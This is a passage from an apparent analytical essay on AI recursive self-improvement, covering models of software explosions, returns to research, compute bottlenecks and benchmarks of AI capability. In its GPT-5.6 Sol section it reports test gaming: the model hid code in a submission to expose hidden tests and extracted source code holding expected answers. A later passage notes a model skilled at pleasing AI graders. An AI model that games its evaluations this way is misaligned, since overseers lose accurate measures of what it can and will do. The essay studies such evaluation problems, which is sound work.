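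Forethought uses a simple example to show how growth in research labour can outpace or fall behind the rising difficulty of finding ideas. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second takes three papers and the third 4.5, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months if the pattern continues. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

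### Two different numbers called r

Ord uses r for the growth exponent, written p here. Forethought uses r for the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The two are easy to confuse because the threshold for both is 1.

Jones's equation connects them. It implies that the percentage growth rate of A is q × L^λ × A^(−β). For that rate to stay constant while research labour grows exponentially, A^β has to grow as fast as L^λ, so A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of L. Cumulative research then doubles as often as labour does, so r equals λ/β. Both r and p are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

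Away from the threshold, the two numbers differ:

| λ | β | p = 1 + λ − β | r = λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.84 times | Singular |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.19 times | Slower than exponential |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.93 times | Singular |

Confusing r with the growth exponent p can lead to large errors. If k is 1 a year and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after four years in the first row. Using that row's r of 1.5 as the growth exponent would give two years. The third row has the same r but takes ten years, because r depends on the ratio of λ to β and p depends on their difference. An estimate of r can therefore show which side of the threshold we are on, but not when A would reach infinity.

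### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate r, one compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research behind it. Most of Forethought's figures come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field as a proxy for research in its study of image recognition:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
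| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is Forethought's own rough calculation. It divides the 28% yearly efficiency gain for the typical class of algorithm by the growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States, which gives 4. Of these fields, Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition because it is closest to modern AI. It also mentions preliminary work by Epoch that suggests r is at least as high for language models.

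These figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as better instructions for a finished model or entirely new abilities. Forethought thinks each of these two omissions could raise r by up to a factor of two, and its best guess is about 1 to 4. Past researchers had more computing power every year, so for a world where computing power stops growing, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that spans the threshold.

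The data also don't match the equation L = C × A. Epoch measured the computing needed to train an image-recognition system, but the equation depends on the computing needed to run one. A discovery that halves the computing needed for training doesn't necessarily let a laboratory run more copies. The laboratory could use the saved computing to train a larger and more capable model instead, but we would then have to say how many of the old AI researchers each new one equals.

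*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, sets the same ratio, λ/β, at 1, exactly on the threshold. It takes software efficiency and research effort to triple every year, counting computing power for experiments as well as people in research effort. Both inputs are uncertain. Other estimates listed in the paper have efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale, or tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still triples, the ratio would be about 0.8 in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

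### Experiments need computing power too

The derivation above assumes that research needs only labour, but AI researchers also run experiments, which use a great deal of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model, and only 10% to final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

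How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back the whole process. The table shows how much research gets done if labour and computing matter equally at the start and only labour grows:

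| Elasticity of substitution | 1.1 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 30 | About 250,000 |

In the first row, a million times as much labour only doubles the amount of research, and a software explosion would stop almost at once. In the last row, fixed computing power slows research down but sets no limit. The rows are nearly identical for a 10% increase in labour, so we can't use small changes in how laboratories mix people and chips to work out which row describes AI research.

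In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity by fitting two versions of a standard model of how inputs combine to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham's paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year later, calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers or twice as many chips. Nobody outside the companies can run such an experiment at the scale that matters.

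Even the case in the middle row makes an explosion much harder. Suppose that labour accounts for a third of research effort, which is roughly the share of salaries in one estimate of the cost of developing a large model. If the other two thirds comes from experiments, and their number stays fixed, doubling the labour raises research effort by only 26%, and r has to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Most of the estimates of r in Forethought's table are below 3.

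Forethought's main reply is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a training method becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments of a given size. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of AI researchers, and the threshold for r returns to 1. This reply depends on small experiments remaining informative. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing, which suggests that small experiments can be informative. But if researchers learn what they need only from experiments as large as the newest model, greater efficiency lets them run larger experiments, but not more of them.

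Forethought adds that plentiful AI labour could improve experiments by catching bugs beforehand and stopping runs as soon as the answer is clear. Researchers could also pursue improvements that need little computing, such as better instructions and tools. Both seem likely to help for a while, but that doesn't show that research can keep accelerating on a fixed set of chips.

Another doubt is that the benefit of algorithmic discoveries may depend on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in AI training helped large models much more than small ones. They describe an extreme case in which capability is T times A or T times T, whichever is smaller, where T is the computing power used for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues also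 point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large computers because they expected to have them, and might look for different methods if their hardware were fixed.

### Efficiency, labour and intelligence explosions

If A rises a thousandfold in the model, a laboratory that could run 10,000 AI researchers can run ten million, but none of them is cleverer than before. Ord therefore argues that models of this kind describe an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion.

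In an efficiency explosion, the same work needs less and less computing power. This becomes a labour explosion only if someone uses the freed computing power to get more work done. If a company's efficiency rose a thousandfold and it cut its computing power a thousandfold, it would have exactly as much AI labour as before. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires machines that can design what their predecessors could not.

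Ord suggests that the labour model may still be useful as a lower bound on the speed of progress. AI researchers that can raise efficiency could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and they would presumably divide their effort between the two to make the fastest progress. Having the second option can't slow them down, so if efficiency gains alone are enough for an explosion, adding gains in intelligence should make it faster still.

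This is persuasive if the rest of the model is right. But the model also assumes that AI can do all of the research, that extra copies find enough useful work, and that a shortage of experiments doesn't hold them back. If any of these assumptions fails, real progress could be slower than the supposed lower bound. The bound also applies to the amount of AI labour, not the range of things AI can do.

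Forethought tries to include new abilities by counting an improvement as a doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. But this measure, like rating AI systems by how many human researchers they equal, stops working once a new model solves problems that no number of old models could solve.

Conversely, some abilities could remain out of reach even if efficiency rose without limit. Ord points to gaps in the training data, as well as to work that nobody can score automatically. Some knowledge is hard to put into words or exists only in particular workplaces, and even a more efficient system can't learn it from data that doesn't contain it. He also distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from those of a particular approach, since even a perfectly efficient neural network might be far less intelligent than another design running on the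 same chips.

Cunningham and colleagues model two kinds of capability. Narrow capability helps AI find better algorithms, while broad capability produces value in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability is part of the feedback loop, so AI could keep getting better at optimising training code, where it can easily check its results, without a similar acceleration in medicine or management. They also allow for spillovers, for example if a narrow system discovers a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

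The loop can stall even within AI research, because any stage of training that AI can't improve limits the total gain, like the slow step in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress may accelerate sharply at first and then slow as the unimproved stage takes up nearly all the remaining cost.

### The time one loop takes

In the equation dA/dt = k × A^p, every gain starts to help immediately. In practice, an AI system has to find an improvement, build it into a successor and often wait for the successor's training to finish. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time", and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular.

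A shrinking doubling time is not enough for a singularity. With p = 2, k = 1 a year and a starting value of 2, A reaches infinity after six months in the continuous equation. If each loop instead takes a year and the whole gain arrives at the end, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million at the start of successive years. This growth is super-exponential, and the doubling time falls from about 7.6 months in the first year to 1.1 months in the fourth. But A is finite on every date, because only a finite number of loops have been completed by then.

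Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Growth through such a loop is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many loops fit into a finite period.
2. The gains in A add up to infinity.

Solomonoff's example, in which doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, meets both. The times add up to four years, and A doubles without end. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec found that much slower progress can also qualify. If the tenth generation of machines is 100 times as fast as the first, the hundredth 10,000 times and so on, the loop times shrink quickly enough. If the tenth is only ten times as fast and the hundredth only 100 times, the loop times shrink too slowly, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit.

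Meeting one condition easily does not make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the loops take 1 month, 1/2 month, 1/3 month and so on, and each multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, 8 and then 2,048 in less than two months, and the next loop multiplies it by 2^2048. But A never becomes infinite, because the loop times have no finite sum. In the second, the loop times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the loops add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to A. A rises by only about 10 in the first nine or ten months, but becomes infinite after about 101 months. Whether a curve is "singular" depends on where it ends up, so the term is a poor guide to how fast the curve rises before then.

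A minimum loop time rules out a singularity. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five take 46.5 months in total and the later ones take a month each. A has risen 64-fold after four years, when it would otherwise have been infinite, and about 260,000-fold after five. Ord thinks a real explosion might follow a similar course, with growth accelerating while AI shortens the loop, then continuing at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally levelling off near some ceiling. If each loop adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the middle phase is linear.

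Burtsev reaches a related result in his own model, where a small advantage can't grow by a factor of more than the recursive reproduction number in each development cycle, however much effort goes into research. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a three-month cycle, the limit is about fivefold growth a year. More researchers can bring growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number can raise it.

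Forethought is more optimistic that the loop time can keep shrinking. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could use a factor of three to shorten its training runs and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. Repeating this could reduce training time to almost nothing. Ord expects the loop time to reach a minimum. The quickest loops, such as rewriting a harness, soon run out of improvements if pursued alone, and slower ones, such as developing a new way of making chips, can take decades.

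Ord's position seems stronger about a true singularity, which would need feedback loops shorter than any physical process. But the dispute matters less to how dangerous takeoff could be. Even without self-sustaining feedback, Forethought calculates that an r of 0.7 and an initial doubling time of one month would make software about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year, before progress slowed markedly.

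### Two judgments that the loop is not yet self-sustaining

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would accelerate if human labour and computing power were held fixed. They call such progress self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case where capabilities reach infinity in a finite time.

In their model, A is the efficiency of training: it doubles when reaching the same capability takes half as much computing. Capability is a separate quantity, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score based on the method of Ho and colleagues. The loop has three links:

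1. More efficient training makes models more capable. An efficiency gain of 1% adds about 0.065 ECI points.
2. More capable models raise research effort. This is the least certain link.
3. More research effort makes training more efficient. With the r of 1 that they assume, 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency.

The loop sustains itself only if a 1% gain in efficiency leads to at least another 1%. One ECI point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1%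 gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of just under 0.6%, so the effect fades.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and engineering is only part of research. Both points suggest that the loop is weaker than they calculate. But errors in their other assumptions could mean that it is stronger. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% figure.

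An average over 16 points also wouldn't show a recent rise in the return per point. If the first eight points raised productivity by 20% in total and the last eight multiplied it by 3.3, the overall gain would still be fourfold, but each of the last eight would add about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return per point is rising. The calculation also leaves out the money that better models earn, which pays for more chips and so strengthens the loop. In a research note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the estimates "very loose and meant to be a first draft", and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

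The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam wrote in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He is concerned with overall capability, which is broader than training efficiency and would have to surge for AI to become superintelligent in general. He expects narrow superintelligence in fields where machines can check their own answers, such as formal mathematics, but he doesn't count that as a runaway.

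Part of Naam's case is that real research is harder for AI than tests suggest. In OpenAI's internal data, its models completed without help 86% of the research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. From benchmark scores, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed that often on tasks of about four hours. He also notes that in Anthropic's data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

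Naam concedes that OpenAI's tasks differ from those in the benchmark. A larger problem is that autonomy is distinct from the strength of the loop, as in Burtsev's model. Figures on unaided work show how far AI is from replacing researchers, but they can't by themselves establish a 5- to 10-fold shortfall.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two judgments could come from different estimates of how much AI speeds up the people who use it. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to reach the threshold. Their paper also cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, much less than Anthropic's engineers reported. With the survey's gains over the same 16 points, the loop would have to be about 3.6 to 7.3 times as strong, which overlaps with Naam's range.

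A shortfall of 5 to 10 times may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because it would close in about 2.3 to 3.3 years if the strength of the loop doubled every year. Naam doubts that AI will become self-sustaining in this way without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he expects returns to keep diminishing. But he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

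## Capability as performance on tests

Estimates of how strongly AI feeds back into AI research usually start from a test score. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other people can check a score by running the test again, which they can't do for intelligence in Good's or Bostrom's sense. But the same AI system's score can vary widely depending on how much the testers let it spend, how often it has to succeed, and what software surrounds it.

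### Best, reliable and affordable performance

In *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a note that METR (2026) published in July, Tom Cunningham describes an agent by a curve that gives its score at each level of spending. The spending can be money, time or tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Suppose that two agents and a person try to speed up a program, with these results:

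| Budget | Agent A | Agent B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| $100 | 50 | 45 | 20 |
| $1,000 | 52 | 70 | 60 |
| $10,000 | 52 | 75 | 90 |

On a budget of $10, agent A scores twice as high as agent B. But A's score levels off at 52, and B's best score is much higher. A customer who only needs a score of 50 should choose A, which gets there for $100, but no budget will get A to 70. An agent's expenditure horizon, as METR calls it, is the largest budget at which the agent keeps pace with a person who spends the same amount. For A it is between $100 and $1,000, and for B between $1,000 and $10,000. Cunningham thinks that on most tasks, agents currently do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

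When a score measures the chance of success, an improvement from 95% to 100% can matter far more than one from 40% to 45%. Some researchers therefore count reliability in "nines", where 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three.

An unreliable agent can still be useful if a program can check its answers. Cunningham's note cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Without such a program, users need another way to pick the right answer. The note also cites work by Brown and colleagues, who found that common methods, such as a majority vote, stop improving after several hundred tries. A system's best performance is therefore a good guide to its usefulness for optimising code, but a poor guide to its usefulness for choosing a research direction.

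Retries also cost money. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds one time in four, a correct answer costs $8 on average. Rising scores would mean less if companies were paying for more and more attempts. To test this, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, capped spending on each task at a set fraction of what a person would cost, and calculated the length of the longest tasks AI systems could complete at least half the time within that cap. Progress was about as fast with caps between a quarter and a thirty-second of the human cost as with no cap.

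Models can also become much cheaper to use without their best scores improving much. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, the blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that in most of OpenAI's own graphs, the new models' top scores were similar to those of Anthropic's Fable and Opus models. But the new models reached any given score at a far lower price. The release therefore showed little progress in best scores but a lot in how many AI researchers a data centre can run.

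### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses an AI system's ability as a length of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR records how long they take. The tasks range from picking out a certain type of file (3 seconds) to converting data from one format to another (56 minutes) and speeding up a program for testing financial trades (8 hours). A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours. For 21 of the original 170 tasks, METR had to rely on researchers' estimates.
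2. An AI agent attempts each task several times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, the agent has to match a human result to succeed.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve passes through 50%.

The curve has a simple form if we write it in terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure):

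odds of success = (h/t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, or a 50% chance of success.

In August 2025, METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted them. An 80% chance is odds of 4, and 137 minutes divided by 25 is about 5.5, so β has to be about 0.81. That fixes the rest of the curve:

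| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5's 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, a factor of 4 to 6, for earlier models. Both horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that pace, about a year and a half after one model can do half of all two-hour tasks, a successor would be able to do 80% of them. Extending the curve to 99% gives GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

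A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore raise its success rate to only about two thirds.

An agent's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times also come from people who were new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Based on the staff's speed, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes might be anywhere from 8 to 27 minutes.

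The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. If METR's tasks are easy for AI systems, every model's horizon is overestimated by a similar factor, so the doubling time doesn't change. From 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity in a finite time.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic harness. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in a preliminary submission that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how one scores these attempts:

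| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference that would represent more than two and a half years of progress if capability doubled every seven months.

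How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we drop the four tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If it had been unable to cheat, it might have solved anywhere from none to all of those four tasks, so its honest ability could lie anywhere from 30% to 70%. Dropping the tasks assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Dropping the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

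How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. If cheating counts as failure, the score measures how often the model does the work somebody wanted, which is what an employer cares about. Counting it as success instead measures how often the model gets the scored result by any means. This is closer to Yudkowsky's optimization power, and it might matter more to someone worried about an AI that escapes control. But breaking into a test doesn't take the same skills as the 270 hours of engineering it replaces, so the highest figure isn't evidence that the model could do that engineering.

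METR concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its best competitors and would not enable fully automated AI research. Both conclusions may be right, but METR based them on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and the time horizon contributed little.

Even when models don't cheat, the test is becoming too easy to measure the best ones precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, explains that the test has very few long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would take on them. A model that passes nearly everything could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. Cunningham's note cites a post by the UK's AI Security Institute that reports the same problem, with success rates too high to calculate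 a horizon when tokens weren't capped. The title of METR's newest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

METR has also used other tests. In September, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including competing to train a small language model on a limited budget and assessing a set of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

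### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way round the limits of any single test is to combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with the method of Ho and colleagues, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A computer then looks for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the known results at once, on the assumption that

odds of success = e^(slope × (capability − difficulty))

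No model has to take every test. If GPT-4 took an easy test and GPT-5 took a hard one, they can still be compared through a middling model that took both. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

On a given test, a point multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount. Suppose that this amount is 1.2 on two tests, one with a difficulty of 150 and one with a difficulty of 170:

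| Model's ECI | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 3% |
| 160 | 86% | 14% |
| 170 | 97% | 50% |

The step from 160 to 170 on the index adds 11 percentage points on the easier test and 36 on the harder one. Two equal steps on the index would look like slowing progress to someone who watched only the easier test, and like accelerating progress to someone who watched only the harder one.

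Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives the model a score of 167 on the index, 17 points more than GPT-5 had 13 months earlier. A November article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference isn't good evidence of acceleration, since the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index.

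Scores that rise by a steady 14 to 16 points a year form a straight line, but as with Elo ratings, that doesn't show whether capability grows linearly. In the example, each ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 6.2.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, concludes, more strongly, that AI capability has no good y-axis. Saying that a model was "a big leap" or that progress is "hitting the wall" requires an interval scale, and he argues that every existing measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it. His argument seems right for claims about the size of a change, but it doesn't rule out comparisons of rank or dates.

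A task that takes a person twice as many hours as another is not always twice as hard, though hours are at least a uniform unit. Some difficult things take no definite amount of time. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* gives the discovery of the laws of electromagnetism as an example, and expresses doubt that all such difficulties can be measured in a common unit of time.

### A model or a model with its tools

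On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on its newest test, ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares how many actions a system and a person need, which fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

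The two harnesses differ mainly in how they handle memory. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
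|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scored higher with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to none than without the adapter at full effort. The setup with the adapter also cost less.

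OpenAI had reported the same effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every move. After OpenAI changed both settings, it scored 38.3%.

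Nobody had altered the model's weights, but a chart of "model progress" would show a threefold gain if its makers switched harnesses between two points. TNW found that press coverage, including its own, had mixed harnesses by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness Astra's lead is still eightfold, but the mixed comparison made it look nearly thirteenfold.

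Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the higher score depended on heavy prompt optimisation and a proprietary harness that rival companies can't use. Rivals' lack of access is a good reason not to rank companies by the 99.9% score. The complaint about prompts doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which manages memory and contains no hints about the games. ARC Prize treats one result as a comparison of models under equal conditions and the other as a measure of how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. It did not claim that Astra is AGI.

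For takeoff, the whole system matters more, because a company that uses AI to build its next model will use the best harness it has. To measure how much of its progress came from new weights, the company has to hold the harness fixed, but that harness may suit one generation of models and severely limit the next. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built a map solver and a planner for a single game. This makes it hard to separate the model from its tools, and the comparison with people is no longer valid either, because they played without a scratch pad.

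### What the tests leave out

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people on social media use METR's time-horizon chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR denies that an 8-hour horizon would mean this. Its tasks are mostly about software, need no background knowledge of a project, and can be scored by a program. Most jobs involve other people and have aims that no program can score.

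Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change during the work or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. One reply to the critics is therefore that clean tests may exaggerate ability but still track the trend accurately. This reply is limited because even the messier tasks were scored automatically. METR had software maintainers review code that had passed a popular automatic test, and according to its *Notes*, they would have rejected about half of it.

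Naam had already found OpenAI's models much weaker on real research than their benchmark scores suggested, and he thinks the trend is wrong too. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) argues that tests favour clear-cut tasks because the scoring has to be mechanical. He also found that the horizon at 80% success in OpenAI's internal data had fallen further behind the forecasts between June and October.

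OpenAI's data allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the middle of each range gives:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
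| October 2026 | About 2 hours 10 minutes | About 16 minutes |

These estimates are crude, because each curve rests on only two data points and the 80% figures lie far outside the measured range. But they suggest that Naam and his opponents could both be right. The horizon on real work at 50% success doubled about every five months, faster than the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found, while the horizon at 80% success hardly changed. OpenAI's agents could sometimes do much longer tasks than before, but they were not much more reliable on short ones.

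Another weakness of the comparison, mentioned in iXBT's article, is that researchers may give agents different tasks as the agents improve. If the new tasks are harder, the figures understate the progress. The average also hides large differences between types of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

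None of these tests measures learning on the job well. An employee on a new project gradually learns its code, its history and the preferences of colleagues, while METR's agents start each task fresh. ARC-AGI-3 does test learning, but only within a game whose rules never change. A system could get full marks on it and still be no better at its work after six months in the same laboratory.

Unstated goals also cause trouble. Thezvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but was poor at working out what the user wanted. It was also very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which looks like capability on a test with automatic scoring. When a task has no checkable answer, such as judging whether a research idea is worth a month of computing time, testers have to rely on human ratings, which are slow and often disagree. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto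 freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's in-house index rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

### What a rising score supports

Rising test scores are good evidence for Chalmers's claim that current methods are extendible. To support that claim, the scores only have to rank models, and newer models beat older ones on almost every test, in more than one harness and at a fixed cost. Rising scores also support the more modest claim that AI systems can take over the parts of AI research that have clear instructions and checkable results.

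Test scores don't support the proportionality thesis. The thesis is about how much better each system can make the next one, and a test of how well GPT-5 fixes bugs doesn't measure how much GPT-5 contributed to GPT-6 Astra. People with more chips and more money could have produced the same scores with no help from AI. Scores over a limited range also can't establish singular growth or the generation time.

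Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the belief that AI will soon automate AI research from the belief that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. People often revise the two together. A fast-rising score suggests that full automation is closer, so it bears directly on the first belief. It bears on the second only when combined with evidence about the strength of each link in the feedback loop.

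## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI's help to AI researchers is one link in the feedback loop, and companies now publish many figures about it. In 2026 Anthropic reported how much of its code AI writes, how much of its research AI leads, and how quickly its models improve. A laboratory can score very high on one such measure and low on another, although people often treat them as measures of the same quantity.

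### Five quantities

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Share of code | The part of a laboratory's accepted code that AI wrote |
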